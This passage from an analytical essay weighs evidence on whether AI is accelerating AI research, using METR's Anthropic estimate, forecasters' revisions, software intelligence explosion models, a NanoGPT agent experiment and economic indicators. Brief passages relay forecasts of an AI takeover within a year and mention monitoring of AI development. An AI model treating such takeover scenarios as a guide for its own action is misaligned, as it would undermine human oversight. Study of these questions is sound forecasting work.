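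This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In reality they would probably do more of whatever had become cheap, for instance by coding ten variants of an experiment instead of two. METR (2026) allowed for this in July with a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use when one input can partly replace another. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor *M*, then

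$$\text{researcher uplift}=M^{\beta}$$

With *β* at 50% and eight times as much code, uplift is 2.8x, compared with 1.8x if the mix of work stays fixed. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. METR also warned that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much useful code, because AI might write more than twice as much code as a person would to do the same thing.

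Speeding up researchers does not speed up AI progress proportionally, because progress also depends on computing power. Writing for Redwood Research in April, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold speedup of research labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a true 12-fold gain on half of researchers' work gives an uplift of about 3.5x, close to the roughly 4x needed to account for the 1.7x attributable to AI on METR's numbers. This close agreement is partly luck, since a slightly different share of coding would have given quite a different answer. But it shows that huge individual gains and a much smaller gain for the company can both be real.

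### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already treated two years of progress in one as a dramatic acceleration. By the time progress is that fast, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2.

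METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that a separate METR review, published the same day, concluded that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The confidence interval for the AECI trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measure is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a threshold of exactly 2 suits it poorly.

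Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

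Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. The statement is some evidence, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But Anthropic also gains if investors believe its AI is speeding up its research.

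### How forecasters revised their views

Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She now works at METR but was not describing her own investigation. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report substantially raised his probability of superintelligence within one to two years.

His reaction is consistent with what he wrote in April, when he said that if labour really were going four times as fast, his median for an Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would move from five years to 2.5. METR's figure for AI's contribution is close to the speed of progress he expected from such a labour speedup.

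In its November update, which Mowshowitz quotes, the AI Futures Project gave the report more weight than any other source. Its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over AI research, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If METR is right, the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

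Paul Christiano went further in talks and a podcast interview that month. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, said an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Shlegeris estimated about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. These revisions add little independent evidence because most of the forecasters had just read the same redacted report.

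Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly. He thinks most of the others should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration in public, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. This criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but less fair for those who distrusted the figures because they came from a company with a stake in the answer. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%.

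Others doubt that any benchmark index can support such large revisions. Naam bases his case against benchmark forecasts on figures from OpenAI and Google, and complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR also has doubts about the index, cautioning that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to define, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up. If those tasks limit AI research, doubling the pace on the others will matter much less than it seems to.

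### How far the result should move the probability

The report's finding was surprising given earlier forecasts. In a 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would become at least three times as fast by 2029, and ten forecasters with excellent records gave a median of 8%, according to @IT's *AI開発が“壊滅的な結末”につながる可能性は？* (2025). METR's central estimate is a doubling, which is easier to reach, but it came about three years before that deadline. Kokotajlo had put the probability of an acceleration like the one that occurred at only about 4%.

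A 4% probability does not mean that the evidence is 25 times likelier in a fast future. Kokotajlo already expected fast progress, so the result must have been surprising even on that assumption. Suppose a forecaster with a 30% credence in a fast future gave a 4% chance to AI roughly doubling Anthropic's pace by October 2026, and thought that three-quarters of this chance lay in fast futures. The likelihood ratio is then

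$$\frac{0.03/0.30}{0.01/0.70}=\frac{10\%}{1.4\%}=7$$

Someone who had reached a credence of 13% after considering time horizons and OpenAI's records would move to 51%.

This assumes that AI really has roughly doubled the pace, which the public evidence cannot establish. Jeffrey's rule handles the doubt. If the doubling has not happened, the credence should fall slightly, from 13% to 12%. A reader who is 60% confident in METR's finding should therefore end up at

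$$0.6\times51\%+0.4\times12\%\approx35\%$$

The doubt reduces the effective likelihood ratio from 7 to 3.7, which may still be too high because AECI and time horizons both measure progress on easily graded coding tasks.

The ratio should be even smaller for people who had already accepted Anthropic's published figure of 1.7x. They might expect METR to confirm an acceleration near 2x in 75% of fast futures and 50% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.5. The lower ratio reflects Mowshowitz's complaint that the evidence had arrived earlier and METR mostly made it more trustworthy.

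More people could judge the redacted evidence without Anthropic publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the material, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A second independent evaluator could also review it under the same confidentiality terms as METR. If that review raised a reader's confidence in the finding from 60% to 90%, their credence in a fast future would rise from 35% to 47%. If it lowered their confidence to 20%, their credence would fall to 20%.

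## Whether faster research feeds on itself

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. This may be a one-time speedup, after which the company keeps making about two years of progress each year. Alternatively, faster research might produce better AI, which speeds up research again, so that the pace keeps rising even if the company adds no chips and hires nobody. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research more than using up the easy discoveries slows it down.

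### When a speedup becomes an explosion

Economists usually model research as a contest between two forces. More effort speeds up progress, but progress makes the next discovery harder. Write *S* for the level of AI software and *E* for research effort:

$$\text{growth rate of }S=c\,\frac{E^{a}}{S^{b}}$$

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows as *S* rises. Doubling the staff speeds up growth once, and then it slows again.

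Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$S^{\,a-b}$$

Growth accelerates only if the returns to research effort, *a*/*b*, are greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

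Take *b* = 1. If *a* is 1.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If *a* is 0.8, the next doubling takes about 15% more. These small differences compound. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| Returns (*a*/*b*) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
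| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years |

A dramatic burst of progress is possible even if returns are below 1, because research effort could jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

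With *a* = 0.8, even a tenfold jump would make progress 6.3 times as fast at first. Growth would then slow, but it would not return to its old rate until software had improved 10,000-fold. That improvement would take just under three years instead of almost seven. The size of the initial jump may therefore matter as much as whether the returns are above 1.

### Estimates from past software progress

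Researchers estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives most weight to language models. The computation needed to train one to a given standard had halved about every 8 months. The cost of running one of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed to that. Eth and Davidson chose a rate between the two and assumed that efficiency doubles twice a year. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings, the returns are 2/1.24, or 1.6.

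Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who checked METR's Anthropic result against public data, collected the published estimates and added his own. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists these:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
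| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running and training language models | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the estimates are not independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) says that it and Forethought's earlier paper both draw heavily on the same set of estimates. The measures of effort are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, for Epoch AI) measures effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields and work that academics did before companies adopted it.

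Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. They warn that this assumes no other bottlenecks. The estimates may also be too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

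The published estimates should therefore change people's probabilities only modestly. There might be an 80% chance of finding central values mostly above 1 if the true returns exceed 1, and a 50% chance if they do not. That likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise the probability of a software explosion, given that AI has taken over AI research, from 30% to 41%.

### How short each round can get

With returns above 1, the simple model reaches infinity in a finite time, as Roodman's model of economic growth does. If *a* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, that happens in less than four years. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line, called an asymptote. Hardly anyone in the field expects infinite progress, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that even approaching an asymptote is harder than the model suggests.

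The model treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI improves in steps. A new system has to be ready before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Since each adds a finite improvement, the total stays finite too. With *T*<sub>n</sub> for the length of the *n*th generation and Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> for the capability it adds, a vertical asymptote requires both

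$$\sum T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum \Delta A_n=\infty$$

Generations can become arbitrarily short and still add up to an unlimited length of time, as they do if they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By contrast, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

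Progress could still be extremely fast even if there is a minimum time per generation. Suppose each generation doubles the level of software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before until it reaches a minimum of three months, roughly how long a large training run can take today. The first five generations would take 23 months. After that, software would double every three months, improving 16-fold a year instead of the initial fourfold. Ord considers a similar path plausible, in which growth accelerates as AI replaces people, settles at a much faster exponential rate and finally levels off.

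Ord's analysis suggests watching how long it takes for one model's research contributions to appear in the next model. Release dates are an imperfect substitute, because companies develop several models at once. Improvements to the software around a model can have a very short cycle, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

He also warns against reading too much into the shape of a capability graph. The same progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could become infinite without AI becoming infinitely intelligent, since an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

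### More copies and better researchers

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

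An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, companies can run ever more AI researchers, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up the research. Capability gains alone let AI do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover all of them and the AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli divides the annual growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, both in natural logarithms, and gets returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in its suite to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After he removes the growth that came from extra computing power, the returns to capability are 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

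Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor to estimate that probability.

The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An estimate based on the price of running models implies a growth rate of 1.17 a year, which would put the returns at about 1.4. The lowest estimate, 0.09 a year, would put them at 0.1. It comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they attributed 2,700-fold to changes that help more as models use more computation, and the low estimate excludes those changes. If such changes cannot keep helping without more chips, past progress is a poor guide to what software alone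 could achieve.

Better data on efficiency would be unusually informative. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. In the model, learning that progress was in the fastest fifth would multiply the odds of an explosion by about 6. AI companies could provide much of this information by publishing each quarter how much computation their models need to reach the same score on a fixed set of tasks.

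Tadepalli's model cannot represent an explosion set off by superhuman judgement, which is an important gap. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Millions of AI researchers could produce a huge number of proposals and then have to wait for chips to test them.

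A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose research effort combines labour *L* and experimental computing power *C*, with *w* as labour's share:

$$E=L^{w}C^{\,1-w}$$

If labour and experimental computing power grew at the same rate in the past, a historical estimate of 1.4 for the returns to labour would include the effect of both. With computing power held fixed, the returns would be only 1.4*w*, where *w* is labour's share. If that share is a half, the returns are 0.7 and progress slows. An explosion would require returns above 1, and therefore a labour share of more than 71%.

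Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale training by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers might learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better AI researchers might improve those predictions.

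Forethought is more optimistic about workarounds, because past software progress has let experiments and training runs use less compute. It also points out that hardware would keep improving after AI took over research. Growth in total computing power could therefore keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not. That would be closer to the slower takeoff that Cotra describes.

### METR's speedrun experiment

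The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR first measured expenditure horizons, also directly tests whether AI agents can improve training software without help. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money.

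METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 142 hours. METR also asked a language model to estimate the work behind every recent record, then raised its estimates because they were too low for the records the contestants had described. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. The figure excludes background reading, general thinking and the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the ideas, so the true cost could be much higher.

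Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips for testing ideas, and METR spent up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of the chips. METR retested each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 claimed turned out to be random noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

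The expenditure horizon, or break-even budget, was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two models that found nothing. People would have achieved about 4% with $10,000, well over twice what Opus 4.8 achieved.

The agents fell behind because they ran out of ideas. They mostly adjusted settings, which the contest's maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, including faster data loading in GPT-5.5's version, but would have rejected others as too closely fitted to this test.

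These budgets depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 break-even | GPT-5.5 break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The trend should be more reliable than any single figure, provided METR keeps the cost of human work and the difficulty of the problem the same. A rising break-even budget would show that agents can keep finding improvements for longer before people become better value. In a note published a few days later, METR (2026) suggests that new models tend to improve most at high spending, where they reach some results that earlier models could not reach at any price. Those gains matter more than doing easy work more cheaply.

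If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the two curves might never cross, leaving no break-even budget. METR says that if this happened across all the work of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. AI could then supply the research effort in the standard model, but whether that effort produced an explosion would still depend on its returns and on computing power for experiments.

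METR's human data suggest that *b* was close to zero as contestants cut training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, because each further 1% cut took about the same amount of labour. METR doubts this would hold more widely. Rough estimates of a few people's hours could easily miss a gradual increase in difficulty.

The experiment also has weaknesses as a measure of AI research in general. It tests agents working alone, although people using AI might do better than either agents or people alone. METR cannot tell whether AI companies have trained their models on this contest. In earlier tests that began from a 2024 record, at least one model reused later contestants' ideas from memory. The NanoGPT contest also gives a quick, exact score, which much of AI research lacks.

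### What would raise or lower the probability

In January 2026 a post on LessWrong, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, listed possible observations and graded many of them by strength. The post concentrates on evidence for an explosion, but the opposite results should count against one:

| Would raise the probability | Strength | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limits | Strong | Progress slows along with chip supplies |
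| A good randomised trial finds compounding gains from research labour | Strong | The gains fade when computing power is fixed |
| Academics with a few chips keep making large algorithmic advances | Strong | Only the companies with the most chips make them |
| Discoveries from small experiments work in large models | Strong | They often fail at large scale |
| Companies with less computing power keep up through talent | Medium | They fall behind |
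| AI makes programmers much faster | Weak | Coding uplift levels off |
| Algorithmic progress hardly slows in the next few years | Fairly weak | New ideas become much rarer |

Coding uplift ranks low because the post predicts that research taste will be the main constraint once AI has automated coding. Recent algorithmic progress is also weak evidence, because it is a poor guide to how hard the undiscovered ideas will be to find.

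The NanoGPT contest provides a little of the stronger evidence. Muon, an optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training), was invented for the contest, and developers have since adopted it widely. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that ideas had been the bottleneck. But people remember the small-scale methods that succeeded at large scale and forget the rest. A company could provide better evidence by choosing 50 promising small-scale results in advance and reporting how many still helped in its largest models.

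Acceleration after chip growth slows would be more convincing evidence. Suppose it has a 50% chance if a software explosion is possible and a 10% chance if it is not. Seeing it would then raise the probability that an explosion is possible from 30% to 68%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 19%. But chip growth may not slow until around the end of the decade, by which time an explosion could already have started. A trial that gave research teams different amounts of AI labour but the same computing power could produce an answer much sooner. The post predicted some evidence within a year and fairly decisive evidence by 2030.

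One commenter doubted that evidence from human research would settle much, because an explosion might depend on some mental ability that AI can increase but people cannot, such as learning far more from each experiment or developing centuries' worth of theory in a short time. The post's author replied that AI researchers would probably resemble a large human workforce at first, so low returns to human effort would still make an explosion less likely to start. That seems right for the early stages, but if the commenter is correct, a later AI might still set off an explosion even if the first one able to replace researchers does not.

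## What revenue, productivity statistics and interest rates show

Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a few companies. Economic data reflect the decisions of far more people: customers who pay for AI, firms that try to produce more with it, and investors who lend money for thirty years. People disagree about how much of a coming transformation would show up in such data in advance.

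### How fast revenue is growing

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). It reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Revenue therefore doubled about every three months on average, but growth slowed during the year. The run rate more than tripled in roughly the first three months, then rose 2.7-fold in the next seven.

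Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than three times its total for 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that growth had slowed to 45%, evidently compared with the previous quarter, which would still compound to 4.4-fold a year. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but its annual run rate is now near $50 billion, so some of Anthropic's growth may have come at OpenAI's expense. Growth in their combined revenue, roughly fourfold a year since 2025, is therefore a better guide to demand for AI than the growth of whichever company is ahead.

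The AI Futures Project uses revenue as a third way to date an Automated Coder, alongside uplift and time horizons. Its forecasters fitted the leading AI company's annualised revenue to capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

$$\text{revenue}=\text{revenue now}\times 10^{(\text{ECI}-\text{ECI now})/15}$$

The formula multiplies projected revenue by ten for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters estimate that the index rises 15 points a year, so projected revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's revenue had for several years. They tied revenue to the index rather than to the date so that projected growth would slow if a chip shortage slowed the index, and speed up if AI sped up AI research.

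They then have to guess how much the leading company will be earning when an Automated Coder arrives. Starting from $81 billion, the choice of growth rate matters even more than the choice of threshold:

| Growth per year | Wait until $1 trillion a year | Wait until $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | 4.7 years | 9.1 years |

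The forecasters expected growth to slow and used a five- to sevenfold increase as their central estimate. The last row roughly matches Anthropic's own target, which PYMNTS reports as $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, only about 2.4 times the October run rate.

Revenue cannot keep growing tenfold a year for long. Starting from $81 billion, one company's revenue would exceed today's entire world output around the beginning of 2030. The supply of chips imposes an earlier limit. An AI company's revenue equals its computing power, multiplied by the share that serves customers, multiplied by what it earns per unit of that computing. If computing power grows three- or fourfold a year, tenfold revenue growth requires the other two factors together to about triple every year. However, the share serving customers cannot exceed 100%, and competition tends to push prices down. *Anthropic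 Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

The filing also shows that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, spending $108 billion a year would correspond to annual revenue of about $184 billion, which would make Anthropic a technology giant in an otherwise ordinary economy.

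Benchmarks are often criticized for not measuring useful work. Revenue is less open to this criticism, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for work that is useless to them. But revenue would also grow quickly if AI were simply becoming a very profitable branch of the software industry. One might expect Anthropic's revenue run rate to at least double by October 2027 in 85% of futures with rapid transformative AI and 65% of those without it. Growth of that size would raise a 5% credence in rapid transformative AI to only 6.4%, while slower growth would lower it to 2.2%.

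How much a stall in revenue should lower the probability of rapid transformative AI depends on its cause. If customers cancelled because the AI did not save them money, the probability should fall more. But if a company ran short of chips, or kept its strongest models for its own research, revenue could level off while AI progress was accelerating.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics should look like if improvements in computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. He then looked for those signs.

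Demand could accelerate economic growth if people spent a growing share of their income on the products that improve fastest, because the fastest-growing part of the economy would then make up more and more of the whole. Nordhaus found that spending had on the whole not shifted that way. When goods become cheap to make, people often spend less of their income on them and more on things like health care, where productivity grows slowly.

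It could also happen through production, if machines and software can easily replace workers. Write *K* for capital, *L* for labour and *ε* for how easily one replaces the other. In a standard model,

$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}}=A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon}$$

where *A* is a constant. If *ε* is above 1, adding capital raises capital's share of income, and growth depends less and less on the limited supply of workers. Say capital starts with 47% of income and capital per worker doubles. With *ε* at 1.25, capital's share rises to 50.5%. With *ε* at 0.8 it falls to 43%, because workers have become the scarce ingredient and firms must pay more for them.

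Under this model, as a singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should climb towards 100%, information technology should make up more of the capital stock, and wages should rise quickly because each worker has much more capital. Nordhaus tested these predictions on data that predate today's AI and concluded that the singularity was not near. According to Kishtainy's summary, most of the conditions were far from being met.

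We can roughly repeat some of these tests with recent US data. The figures cover nonfarm businesses and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | 2.1% over the year, after 2.3% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2024 |
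| Faster output growth | 2.3% over the year |
| A rising capital share | Labour's share 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Fast-rising wages | Hourly pay up 1.0% over the year after inflation |

Only the capital share is clearly moving in the direction we would expect under rapid transformative AI, but ordinary automation could also explain this, since it can shift income from workers to owners for decades without causing explosive growth. Kishtainy points out that output per worker rose while real wages stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution, and that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century despite productivity gains.

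### What the productivity figures can hide

Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked hardly changed. But a single quarter is a poor guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4% in August, and the bureau had revised this to 2.1% by November.

Averages over several years are more reliable. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. AI is unlikely to explain most of this improvement, because the best recent year was 2024, before AI could do much programming by itself, and growth has been slower since.

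AI is also still too small to change national statistics much. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI is just over 0.1% of world output, which is about the same as steam engines' share of British income before 1800. If the two companies' revenue keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach about $2 trillion in late 2028, and the increase in the final year alone will be more than 1% of world output. If national statistics still showed no effect by then, AI's small size would be a much weaker explanation.

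Gains can also come late because firms have to reorganise first. When factories electrified, many owners began by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor, which changed little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The gains from computers were similarly delayed. Kishtainy recalls the economist Robert Solow's remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

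Reorganisation can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. If a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI, its measured output per employee falls by 5%. The five are developing valuable procedures and skills, but national accounts mostly don't count these as output. Later the firm produces more with the same staff, and measured productivity growth overstates the improvement.

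This effect lowers measured growth only while the share of effort going into reorganisation is rising. If that share rose by one percentage point in a year across the whole economy, measured growth would be about one point too low. The effect could therefore hide an early acceleration from 2% to 3%, but not a transformation that had already raised growth to 10%.

### Whether diffusion sets the pace

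The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, and they see AI's slow spread so far as evidence for this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of better AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the much slower adaptation of firms, laws and habits. They argue that better methods may arrive every few months, but people and institutions limit the speed of the later steps, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

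If they are right, productivity and the share of working hours in which people use AI are better indicators than anything that happens inside an AI company. Their view has some support from the definition of transformative AI, which requires AI to change the world and not just the laboratory. The remarkable speed at which businesses have started paying for AI is some evidence against them. Anthropic had 500 customers spending over $1 million a year in February 2026 and more than 1,000 less than two months later. But firms can buy AI long before they work out how to use it well.

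The main disagreement is over whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can improve very quickly. AI companies are unusually willing to reorganise around their own products, and they can automate their own research without permission from hospitals or factories. People who expect a fast takeoff think that is enough to produce AI far better than today's while the rest of the economy still looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even a brilliant AI has to learn by trying things in the world, which takes time. Their argument seems like a strong reason to expect economic effects to lag behind capable AI, but a weaker reason to expect capable AI itself to come late.

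This disagreement determines how much slow productivity growth should count. Suppose that without rapid transformative AI, productivity growth has a 95% chance of staying below 3% a year through 2027. A reader who thinks AI research can run ahead of the economy might put that chance at 80% even with rapid transformative AI, so observing such growth would lower their probability of rapid transformative AI from 5% to 4.2%. A reader who thinks AI must first spread through the economy might put the chance at only 40%, and would go from 5% to 2.2%.

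### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors can act on expected growth before it arrives. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should already be high if markets expect transformative AI.

The argument starts with someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. If consumption grows at rate *g*, an extra dollar next year is worth only

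$$e^{-s\times g}$$

times as much as one today, where *s* is how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to feast and famine. Impatience, *d*, reduces its value further. A loan at real interest rate *r* pays back more than a dollar, and people are content neither to borrow more nor to lend more when the two effects balance:

$$e^{r}\times e^{-d}\times e^{-s\times g}=1$$

Taking logarithms gives

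$$r=d+s\times g$$

With *s* = 1 and *d* = 1%, growth of 2% means a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone came to expect growth of 10%, the rate would rise by 8 points, to 11%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more.

Expected catastrophe also raises rates, because nobody saves for a future in which they will be dead. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year. If this person borrows $10, they expect to have to repay it only half the time, so borrowing looks attractive at any interest rate below 100%. For small risks, an annual extinction probability of *h* simply adds *h* to the rate:

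$$r\approx d+h+s\times g$$

Expecting a disaster that they would survive lowers interest rates, because people save more to live on afterwards. Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

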